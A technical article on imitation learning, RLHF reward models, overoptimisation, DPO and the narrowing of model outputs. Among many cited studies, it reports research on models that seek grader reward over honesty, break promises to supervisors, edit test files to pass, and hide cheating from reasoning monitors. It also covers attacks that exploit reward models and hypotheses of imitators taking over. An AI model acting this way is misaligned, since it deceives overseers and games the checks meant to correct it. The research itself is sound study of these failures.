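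These tests stayed close to real photographs, though, and a search for the most facelike image could end far from them. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* added that hardening requires a list of the changes an attacker may make and a correct label for every altered example. Researchers can assume that a slightly altered photograph of a bird still shows a bird, but they have no such rule for plans that could change the world. People's judgements of those plans may also contain errors that a search could exploit.

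### Training a machine to imitate people

A machine could avoid searching for the highest-scoring outcome by doing what a person would do. Soon after the first GANs appeared, Christiano proposed a version of this in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, on the website Arbital. In his scheme, a human called Hugh supplies the real data, and Arthur, the AI system in training, acts as a GAN's generator. Eva, a second AI system, acts as the discriminator, seeing their work and guessing who did it.

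Hugh can change what he does, unlike the photographs in a dataset. He must complete the task, such as writing a clear explanation, but he tries to do it in a way that Eva will mistake for Arthur's, while Arthur tries to pass for Hugh. Christiano gives the example of a video game in which Hugh sometimes collects a star and Arthur can't learn how. Eva might then identify Hugh by the stars, and Arthur would waste effort trying to collect them instead of scoring points. If Hugh stops collecting them, Eva has to find another difference, and Arthur can learn the rest of the game.

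If Eva can tell success from failure, the scheme works unless she can divide all the ways of doing the task into two groups, one that Hugh can't use and one that Arthur can't. Arthur therefore learns only what both of them can do in a similar way. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, Arthur doesn't learn to move, even though he can crawl. Christiano hoped to get past this limit by repeating the process with human demonstrators who have AI assistants, but he wasn't sure how often that would work.

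The scheme is meant to be safe because nobody in it except Hugh chooses actions for their effects on the world. If Arthur did something catastrophic, Eva could recognise it as something Hugh wouldn't do. But Arthur is still optimising against a learned score, so the scheme relies on Eva's continued training on Arthur's latest behaviour for protection. Arbital notes that experiments with GANs show that the two must be kept roughly equal in ability. Eva's reasoning must also be clear enough for Hugh to adapt to it.

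In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter make a broader case for imitation. They argue that an advanced imitator probably wouldn't seize control and let everyone die, because that would be an extremely poor imitation of a person. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. Cohen and Hutter also answer six objections, most of which describe a component inside the imitator that takes control of its behaviour.

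Yudkowsky objects that predicting human actions accurately may require decisions about what to think about, so the imitator might contain a component whose goal is accuracy. That component might try to take over the world, since more resources help with most goals. Cohen and Hutter reply that its decisions have only ever had visible effects inside the computer, before each prediction was finished. The simplest theory that fits this experience is that its decisions have no other effects, and a component that held this theory would have no reason to try to influence the world. The imitator does need to know a lot about the world to predict people. But to compare its options, the component would also need a theory of how actions it has never taken would change the world, which would make its model more complicated.

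Christiano had suggested that one of a very powerful predictor's hypotheses might be that intelligent beings in another universe are broadcasting its data. These beings would reproduce human behaviour faithfully until they made a deliberate "mistake" that gave them influence over our world. He considered this argument only possibly correct. Cohen and Hutter answer that such beings would have to choose which world to imitate from some distribution of possible worlds, so the predictor could use a simpler hypothesis in which its data came straight from that distribution. If describing the beings took 20 extra bits, a predictor that halves a hypothesis's weight for each bit would give the hypothesis with the beings about a millionth of the weight of the simpler one. The dispute is over how many extra bits the description would take, which nobody has calculated.

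Imitation could also fail through inaccuracy, without any hidden agent, and the training objective affects this risk. Suppose an imitator does something no human would do in 1% of cases and is otherwise perfect. Its forward KL is only 0.01 nats, so correcting the error would barely improve the likelihood. An optimal discriminator would give each of those actions a score of 0, which makes the adversarial objective better suited to removing them. But if the inhuman action comes up once in a million decisions, a batch of 10,000 has only a 1% chance of containing it, and a discriminator can't learn to reject an action that never appears in its training data. For a face generator, an error that rare means an occasional face of green goo, which anyone can recognise and delete.

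## Reward models: what happens when a policy is trained against them

People can often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't have written either one. Developers of language models use such judgements to go beyond imitation through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's comparisons of answers, fit a reward model to those comparisons, and train a policy to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Fitting the reward model is likelihood training, but training the policy is more like training a GAN's generator, because the policy learns from another network's scores.

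### From comparisons to a policy

Let r(x, y) be the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry formula, from 1952, turns the scores of two answers into the probability that a person prefers a to b:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)),

where σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. If y_w is the answer a person preferred and y_l the one they rejected, training minimises the average of

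−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

This loss is the negative log-likelihood of people's choices, so with enough comparisons, minimising it also minimises the forward KL from those choices to the model's predictions. Chi and colleagues trained their discriminator for distillation with the same loss, but they always used the teacher's answer as the preferred one, so nobody had to judge the answers.

The policy is then trained to maximise, on average over prompts,

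E_policy[r(x, y)] − β · KL(p_policy ‖ p_reference).

The reference model is usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this training, and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. To find the best policy, define

p\*(y | x) = p_reference(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for the reward gives r = β log(p\*/p_reference) + β log Z. Substituting that into the objective for one prompt gives

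β log Z(x) − β · KL(p_policy ‖ p\*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when the policy equals p\*. So p\* is the best policy, and training reduces the reverse KL from the policy to p\*. Human preferences affect p\* only through r, so any error in the reward model becomes part of the target.

The exponential can greatly amplify a small error in the reward. Suppose the reference model gives a certain bad answer once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 1.5, while every other answer scores 0. The best policy then gives the bad answer about 0.2% of the time at β = 0.2 and 77% of the time at β = 0.1.

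*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses the same formula to remove the separate reward model. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, any policy can be treated as the best policy for some reward, namely β log(p_policy/p_reference) + β log Z. Both answers in a comparison have the same Z, so it cancels when this reward goes into the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss is then the average of

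−log σ(β log[p_policy(y_w | x)/p_reference(y_w | x)] − β log[p_policy(y_l | x)/p_reference(y_l | x)]).

Developers can minimise this loss directly, without reinforcement learning. This method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), therefore fits the policy to people's choices by maximum likelihood, and the policy also serves as the reward model.

DPO's loss depends only on how the two answers' probabilities change relative to each other. Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B 30% probability each, and a person prefers A. A policy that gives them 45% and 3% has the same loss as one that gives them 15% and 1%. The second policy gives 84% of its probability to answers that nobody compared, and it makes the preferred answer half as likely as it was under the reference model.

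### A discriminator that has stopped learning

A GAN's discriminator can correct its mistakes because it keeps training on the generator's latest samples, which a program can label as fake.

In the basic form of RLHF, the reward model stays fixed while the policy changes, like a discriminator that has stopped learning. The policy's new answers may be better or worse than the old ones, so nobody can label them automatically, and asking people to label them is expensive.

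Freezing a reward model can do harm because the human comparisons it was trained on only constrain its scores for answers similar to those people saw. Training moves the policy towards whatever answers score highest, and these may be quite different. If the reward model scored every possible answer correctly, freezing it would do no harm, because people's preferences needn't change when the policy does. A GAN's optimal discriminator, by contrast, has to change as the generator improves.

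### Where true quality turns down

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far a policy can be optimised against a reward model before overoptimisation becomes a problem. The researchers needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. On 90,000 of those labels, they trained smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score, which stood in for true quality.

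They optimised the proxy score by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the unchanged policy and keeps the highest-scoring one, and by reinforcement learning, mostly with no KL penalty. Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence from the original policy of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats at n = 1,000 and 10 nats at n = 60,000.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted both curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy. A square root is expected if the scores of the original policy's answers follow a Gaussian with standard deviation s. Multiplying the policy's probabilities by exp(r/β), where r is the score, then raises the average score by s²/β at a KL of s²/(2β²), so the gain is s√(2 · KL).

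The fitted curves have two positive coefficients, a and b, which take different values for the two methods. The other rows of this table follow from the formulas:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in true quality | d(a − bd) | d(a − b log d) |
| Distance d at the peak | a/(2b) | exp(a/b − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | a²/(4b) | b · exp(a/b − 1) |
| Distance at which the gain is lost | a/b | exp(a/b) |

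For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gain from best-of-n sampling peaks at a KL of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples. The whole gain is lost at four times the peak KL for best-of-n and about 7.4 times the peak KL for reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

One riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows what the selection can do. These are some of the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy picked:

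| n | Answer, shortened | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Results for single questions don't follow the average curve closely, as the recovery at the end shows. The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, which most people would probably call a mistake. The experiment measures how far one reward model departs from another, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't measure any gap between the gold model and what people want.

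Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so true quality peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Repeating the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference. A policy five times as large gained less from training but peaked at nearly the same KL.

At a given KL divergence, policies trained with and without the KL penalty had the same gold score, so the penalty gave about the same protection as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

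For true quality to fall, the proxy's errors must be larger on unusual answers. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and then give its highest scores to answers that are far too long. Gao and colleagues think errors of this kind account for most of b. Random errors alone can't explain the fall. If the proxy score were the true score plus independent Gaussian noise with the same variance as the true score, true quality would keep rising half as fast as the proxy score, however strong the optimisation.

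They also estimated what fresh labels would be worth. Suppose people label new answers and the researchers fit a new reward model k times, at equal intervals along the way. If a and b stay the same in every round and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)), and the total is

d(a − b log d + b log k).

At the distance where a single round peaks, three rounds would give 2.1 times the gain. A GAN is the extreme case, with a new round at almost every step. The formula can't hold that far, because it grows without limit as the number of rounds, k, increases. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail when the rounds became too short, but they didn't test it.

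DPO policies also get worse if they move too far from the reference model, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL, although a quadratic in d fitted about as well. Correcting for answer length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

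### How far a given number of comparisons can go

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a Gaussian with standard deviation s, and a share q of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. They proved that no method can use M comparisons and a KL of at most K to gain more than

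s · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2qM))).

The K part is the square-root rule again, and the M part comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of the roughly 2qM relevant ones. The best of m Gaussian draws is at most about s√(2 log m) above the average.

This bound implies that a small increase in gain requires many more comparisons. If every answer were relevant (q = 1), 10,000 comparisons would allow a gain of at most 4.5 standard deviations, and a million would allow 5.4. The bound also suggests that developers should let K grow only as fast as the logarithm of M. With a smaller K they waste information from the comparisons, and with a larger one they risk exploiting the reward model's errors.

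The proof assumes that the reward model gives the expected true reward of each answer, based on the comparisons. Under that assumption, optimising the score further can't lower quality on average, so the proof doesn't imply that quality will fall. But a real reward model can be confidently wrong about answers on which it has no information.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a reward model of 70 billion parameters as the source of truth. It labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers, to which they fitted proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they measured the best true quality that best-of-n sampling reached with n up to 8,192. These are the fits for the smallest proxy, where an R² of 1 would be perfect:

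| Gain grows in proportion to | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The first two rows are too close to tell apart. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M when the labels had no noise. The pattern persisted when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. So the evidence for sharply diminishing returns is strong, but the exact formula is less certain. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy, and they used no human judgements.

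### Letting the reward model learn from its failures

If new human labels are too expensive, perhaps a program can find the reward model's mistakes and correct them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a second policy, the attacker, to do this. The attacker looks for answers that the target reward model scores above the average for the prompt but another reward model scores very low. Its reward for such an answer is

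r_target(x, y) − λ · r_other(x, y),

with λ usually above 1. The researchers then added about 1,000 pairs to the human comparisons, each with an ordinary answer marked as preferred and an attacker's answer marked as rejected. They refitted the reward model from scratch and repeated the attack. After two rounds it no longer worked.

The first targets of the attack were three leading reward models. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the attacker's answer above an ordinary one but a judge preferred the ordinary one.

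| Reward model | A flaw it rewarded | Success, human judges | Success, DeepSeek-R1 | Success, Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27B | Repeating the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70B | Gibberish inside a long answer | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340B | No punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Ordinary optimisation against the same reward models succeeded only 18% to 24% of the time with human judges, so the attacker found mistakes that a normal policy rarely reaches.

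The corrected reward models, which were smaller (8 billion parameters), let policies train for two to three times as many steps before their quality fell below its starting level. Peak quality improved only a little, and the score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, rose from 83.3 to 84.0. Adversarial training therefore mostly made the reward model harder to exploit, without teaching it much more about what people prefer. The whole process took three times the computing power of ordinary RLHF. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the policies worse, possibly because the attacks were too similar.

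The attacker's answers were labelled "rejected" for training because two reward models disagreed about them, not because a person had judged them. That label is a guess, whereas a GAN can label every generated sample as fake and always be right. Bukharin and colleagues tested the guess in a synthetic setting, where they treated a larger reward model's scores as true quality. Disagreement was a good warning sign among the attacker's answers, where its correlation with true quality was −0.70, but among ordinary answers the correlation was only −0.05. The method can't find mistakes that both reward models share, and reward models fitted to similar comparisons probably share many.

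*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) replaces human preferences with a target policy. Its method, POLAR, trains a reward model to recognise whether answers come from the same policy or different ones. The reward for a policy in training then depends on how closely it resembles a chosen target. Training examples are easy to produce because any language model can generate as many answers as needed. Training with these rewards raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 20 benchmarks from 47.4% to 56.3%, and that of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 64.5% to 70.5%. These figures compare each model with its earlier version, so they don't show how much a conventional reward model would have achieved.

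POLAR is closer to a GAN than to RLHF, since its true distribution is the target policy's. Whoever chooses the target decides what counts as good, and a reward for resemblance does not penalize the policy for copying the target's mistakes. The same applies to the adversarial distillation methods of 2026, whose discriminators can keep learning throughout training because a teacher model can readily supply new answers. The results of *SODA* suggested that constant discriminator updates may not be essential even for these methods.

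### Learning what the grader rewards

A policy can overoptimise a reward model without representing how it is scored. For example, it can drift towards long answers just because they scored well. A more capable model might learn that a grader exists, work out what it rewards, and aim for that in new situations. During training, such a model would behave exactly like one that tries to do what the user wants, as long as the grader rewards what the user wants.

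Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested models for reward-seeking by changing what they believed about the grader. They made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one set, the grader prefers one way of writing a piece of code and users prefer another. The other set reverses the two preferences. If each copy then follows the preference it was taught the grader has, the researchers call the original model reward-seeking. Users disagree with the grader in both sets because a model might otherwise copy the grader's preference on the assumption that users share it.

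They applied the test to four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints more strongly favored the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they hadn't simply become more responsive to authority in general.

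Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then couldn't finish its task without it. Half the invented documents had the grader rewarding completed tasks and OpenAI's leadership demanding honesty, and the other half had the reverse. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise:

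| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was the more honest of the two when the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who tested it only under those conditions would conclude that training had made it more trustworthy.

Models trained to cheat on coding tests gave similar results. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that passed tests by editing the test files. On one choice of coding style, beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points and the cheating version's by 86. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit tests.

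The o3 evidence comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. On two of the four main coding tests, the increase was small or uncertain. Training on invented documents may also change a model in ways the researchers didn't intend. When tested on models with known loyalties, the method usually identified the correct loyalty, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The graders in these experiments were automated code checkers, so the results apply only indirectly to reward models fitted to human comparisons.

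Højmark and colleagues suspect that reward-seeking will be hard to train away, because penalising bad behaviour may only teach the model what the grader penalises. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small experimental run in which training pressure on a model's written reasoning cut mentions of cheating by 61%. However, signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

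## Preference training and the range of answers a model gives

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the rest prefer B. With enough comparisons, the fitted reward model scores A higher than B by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. This difference matches the raters' split exactly, because σ(log 1.5) = 0.6. The best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor proportional to exp(reward/β), so the odds of A over B are the reference odds times 1.5^(1/β).

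| β | Share of A if the reference gives it 50% | Share of A if the reference gives it 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 49% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 96% |
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 99.93% |

If raters choose answer A over answer B 60% of the time, a policy that reproduced their choices would give A 60% of the time. When β, the weight on the KL penalty, is 1, that happens only if the reference model is evenly split between the two. At small β, the policy gives A almost every time. DPO has the same optimum, so removing the separate reward model doesn't help. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximising the reward with no KL penalty turns the language model into a degenerate distribution.

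### Why the best policy is narrow

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that this narrowing occurs because the target distribution itself usually has one peak. At β = 0.001, which the paper describes as common, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely in the target as another that was equally likely before training. People often blame the narrowing on reverse KL, which favours one peak when a model can't represent two, but the paper argues that a language model is flexible enough to match a target with many peaks under either reverse or forward KL. Penalising forward KL instead changes the shape of the target, though the new target can be just as narrow.

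If two answers have equal rewards, their ratio in the best policy is the same as in the reference model, whatever β is. For example, if the reference model writes one correct proof 15 times less often than another with the same reward, so does the best policy. If the rarer answer has a higher reward, β determines which answer is more likely. In one example, the common answer scores 0.75 and the rare one, about 6.7 times less likely under the reference model, scores 1. The best policy gives them equal probability only when β is about 0.13, and it favours the common answer above that value and the rare one below it.

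GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up with a single answer, usually 1, which the untrained model already favoured. The formula doesn't fully explain this, since it implies that the original ratio of 1s to 2s should survive. Training probably added to the collapse, because the more common answer gets reinforced more often while the model is still learning the task.

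Their remedy changes the rewards of all answers above a quality threshold. If z is the good answer that the reference model finds most probable, every other good answer y gets the reward

R(z) + β(log p_reference(z) − log p_reference(y)).

In the formula for the best policy, the bonus for rarity cancels the reference probability, so all good answers become equally likely. The test of this method used open-ended chat prompts and a 1.7-billion-parameter model. RLOO in the table is a reinforcement-learning method similar to GRPO.

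| Training | Score from the training reward model | Score from another reward model | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| Adjusted rewards, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| Adjusted rewards, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The standard errors in the last column are about 0.25, so ordinary training did little measurable harm to variety here, and only the last row shows a clear gain. This method also would not recover the raters' preferences, because if A and B both passed the threshold, it would give each one half the time.

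The method in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to matching a distribution. It divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so the reward for an answer shrinks as that answer becomes more common. Training settles when this ratio is the same for every outcome, which makes the probabilities proportional to the original rewards. If the reward were the share of raters who prefer an answer, and 60% preferred A, the policy would give A 60% of the time.

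### Comparison with mode dropping in GANs

Like the usual GAN discriminator, a reward model scores each answer separately, so it doesn't penalise repetition directly. Unlike a discriminator that keeps training, a frozen reward model gives an answer the same score however often the policy chooses it, so only the KL penalty discourages the policy from always choosing the same one.

The usual explanations for mode dropping in GANs, such as a weak discriminator or poor optimisation, don't apply to the 60/40 example. Even a perfect reward model and perfect optimisation lead to 98% at β = 0.1, and better training only brings the policy closer to that figure. (A small β made the optimum overshoot in much the same way when Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned image models.)

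A GAN can also give some content a probability of exactly zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL-penalised policy can't do this if the reference model gives every answer some probability, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. That conclusion is too strong, because at β = 0.001 the best policy in the 60/40 example gives B a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷⁶ and would never produce it in practice.

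### Measured losses of diversity

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model before and after reinforcement learning. The model had first learned to summarise Reddit posts through supervised fine-tuning, which is likelihood training on example answers. The researchers then trained it against a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons, with β = 0.05. For each of 500 posts, they drew 16 summaries and measured how varied the wording was, how far apart the meanings were according to a sentence-encoding network, and how often the summaries contradicted one another.

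Reinforcement learning greatly reduced the variety of wording and meaning among summaries of the same post, but hardly changed how often they contradicted each other. It also made summaries of different posts slightly more alike. Best-of-16 sampling with the same reward model did not have this effect on the measures of wording and meaning. On a second task, following instructions, reinforcement learning caused no meaningful loss of diversity by these measures, though they may not suit long answers.

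As β rose from 0.01 to 1, both diversity and quality fell. This contradicts the formula, in which a larger β pulls the policy back towards the more varied supervised model. The trained policies were therefore probably not close to the best policy, and the 60/40 calculation can't predict how much diversity a real training run will lose.

Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*, adapted nearest-neighbour precision and recall scores from image generation to text. They gave Llama 2, Mistral and other models the first ten words of web pages, collected 4,000 continuations from each model, and compared them with real pages using features from GPT-2. Chat models had higher precision and lower recall than the pretrained models they came from, which resembles the effect of truncation or guidance on an image generator.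 MAUVE, a single score for the match between two sets of texts, showed no clear difference between the chat and pretrained models.

The test measured recall against web text, which chat models aren't trained to reproduce, so their lower recall doesn't show that they missed answers people prefer. Preference training may not be the only cause of the lower recall, since the chat models included Vicuna, which learned from example conversations. The chat models regained much of their recall when Le Bronnec and colleagues asked for biographies and put several examples in the prompt.

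The developers of Tulu 3, a family of models, released a checkpoint after each training stage, so the effects of the stages can be compared. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, had the 70-billion-parameter versions continue poems and scored the diversity of the continuations from 0%, for identical meanings, to 100%. The pretrained model scored 45.4%, the supervised model 20.8%, and the model after preference training with DPO 10.8%. Preference training roughly halved the diversity, but the larger fall came earlier, from supervised fine-tuning, which is likelihood training. The supervised model may still have matched its data well, because example answers from a few sources may be less varied than the web.

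The training data also seems to matter as much as the method. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model, across 15 tasks. Two lines of the model went through the same sequence of supervised training, DPO and reinforcement learning on different data, and lost different amounts of diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models are more varied than the target distribution, and that supervised training on samples from the target can correct both too much variety and too little.

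### Distributions that a model can describe but not sample

*Training language models for controlled stochasticity* reports that the language model Qwen3 picks Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts for which every option should be equally likely, and more than 94% of calls gave the same option. For some prompts, the top option's score was over 14 nats ahead, or odds of more than a million to one. Doubling the temperature would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one.

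A different prompt can recover some of the missing variety. Zhang and colleagues asked models for five answers with a probability for each, instead of one answer at a time. With this prompt, the Tulu model after DPO kept about two-thirds of the pretrained model's diversity, compared with a quarter for ordinary prompts. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states, its stated probabilities were close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of web text (KL divergence of 0.12), whereas ordinary prompts repeatedly produced California and Texas.

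Part of the gain comes from asking for several answers together. People rated how different pairs of jokes were on a scale from 1 to 4, and the average was 1.83 for separate requests, 2.93 for a plain list of five and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. Adding probabilities mattered more for poems, where the averages were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39 in the same order.

### A preference for familiar text

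Zhang and colleagues also proposed a cause that lies in the comparisons themselves. Psychologists have found that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters do too, the reward for an answer y to a prompt x is roughly

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log p_reference(y | x),

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α measures the preference for typical text. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

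p\*(y | x) ∝ p_reference(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β).

Among equally useful answers, the policy therefore raises the reference model's probabilities to a power above 1, which is the same as lowering the temperature. Suppose the reference model tells three equally good jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.1, the power is 5, and the policy tells them 92%, 7% and 1% of the time.

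The estimates of α come from 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked equally correct. The more probable answer in a pair tended to get a higher helpfulness rating, with α at 0.57 when one pretrained model supplied the probabilities and 0.65 with another. These estimates use the average log-probability per token, so they can't be used directly in the formula for whole answers. Even among equally correct answers, the more typical one may have been clearer or better organised, in which case part of α is a reasonable preference rather than a bias. Either way, more comparisons wouldn't remove the effect, because a reward model that fit the raters perfectly would reproduce it.

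### When raters differ for unrecorded reasons

A 60/40 split between answers A and B can arise in two ways. Each rater might choose A 60% of the time, or 60% of raters might always choose A and the rest always B. If each person makes one anonymous comparison, the data looks the same in both cases. Asking each person twice would distinguish the cases, since raters who waver would repeat their choice only 52% of the time.

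In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for information missing from the preference data, such as who the rater was and which criteria they used. They proved that ordinary preference learning combines preferences across hidden contexts by a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each option by how often it beats the others. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, and every pair is compared equally often. B then ranks first because it wins 70% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, even though most raters prefer A.

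| Answer | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

The fitted reward model scores B about 0.31 points higher than A, although most raters prefer A. With an evenly split reference model and β = 0.1, the policy gives B 95% of the time. Without C in the comparisons, it would give A 98% of the time, so including C, which every rater ranks below B, changes the most frequent answer from A to B. Hadfield-Menell noted in a talk, *Preference Learning in Alignment*, that raters can exploit this. If the majority falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 40% and the policy would favor A again.

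Distributional preference learning fits a range of possible scores to each answer instead of one number. In this example, A's scores would be spread widely because 40% of raters put it last, while no rater puts B last. A developer could then avoid answers that some people strongly dislike. Siththaranjan and colleagues report that using the method in RLHF made chatbots less vulnerable to prompts designed to bypass their safety training. But the method doesn't by itself make a policy reproduce the raters' split.

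*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats each group's preferences as a separate goal and looks for policies that can't be improved for one group without becoming worse for another. When the only answers are A and B, every mixture of the two meets that standard, so someone still has to choose a mixture. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue that comparisons between two answers are not enough to identify the groups, and that raters need to compare three.

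### Should the policy give the favourite?

If 60% of users prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, and each user asks once and can't say which group they belong to, always giving A satisfies 60% of them. A policy that matches the raters, giving A 60% of the time and B 40%, satisfies only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. For a factual or medical question, a user has even less reason to want a typical answer instead of the best one.

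Preference training can also narrow a model's answers while increasing the variety among the usable ones. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) counted only differences in meaning among answers that were good enough to use. Preference-trained models had less varied wording, but they scored higher on this measure because more of their answers were usable. For example, a model that produces 20 usable answers in 100 attempts, all different, offers less choice than one that produces 90 usable answers of 30 different kinds.

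The 52% figure assumes that a user gets one attempt and that everyone's preference matters equally. A user who prefers B and asks three times has a 78% chance of seeing it from the policy that matches the raters, but only a 5% chance from the policy at β = 0.1. If the minority cares much more than the majority, giving A every time may be the worse choice, and pairwise comparisons don't record how much people care. The Bradley-Terry formula treats the 40% preference for B as random departures from a shared scale of quality. As with contaminated data, the comparisons alone can't show whether a minority is noise or a real part of the target.

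Narrow answers also cause problems when people use many of them together. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 mathematics problems each, then fine-tuned three smaller models on them. Training on problems requested one at a time lowered average accuracy from 32.8% to 30.6%, while training on the most varied set raised it to 37.5%. Human writing can also become less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser in which AI help improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike.
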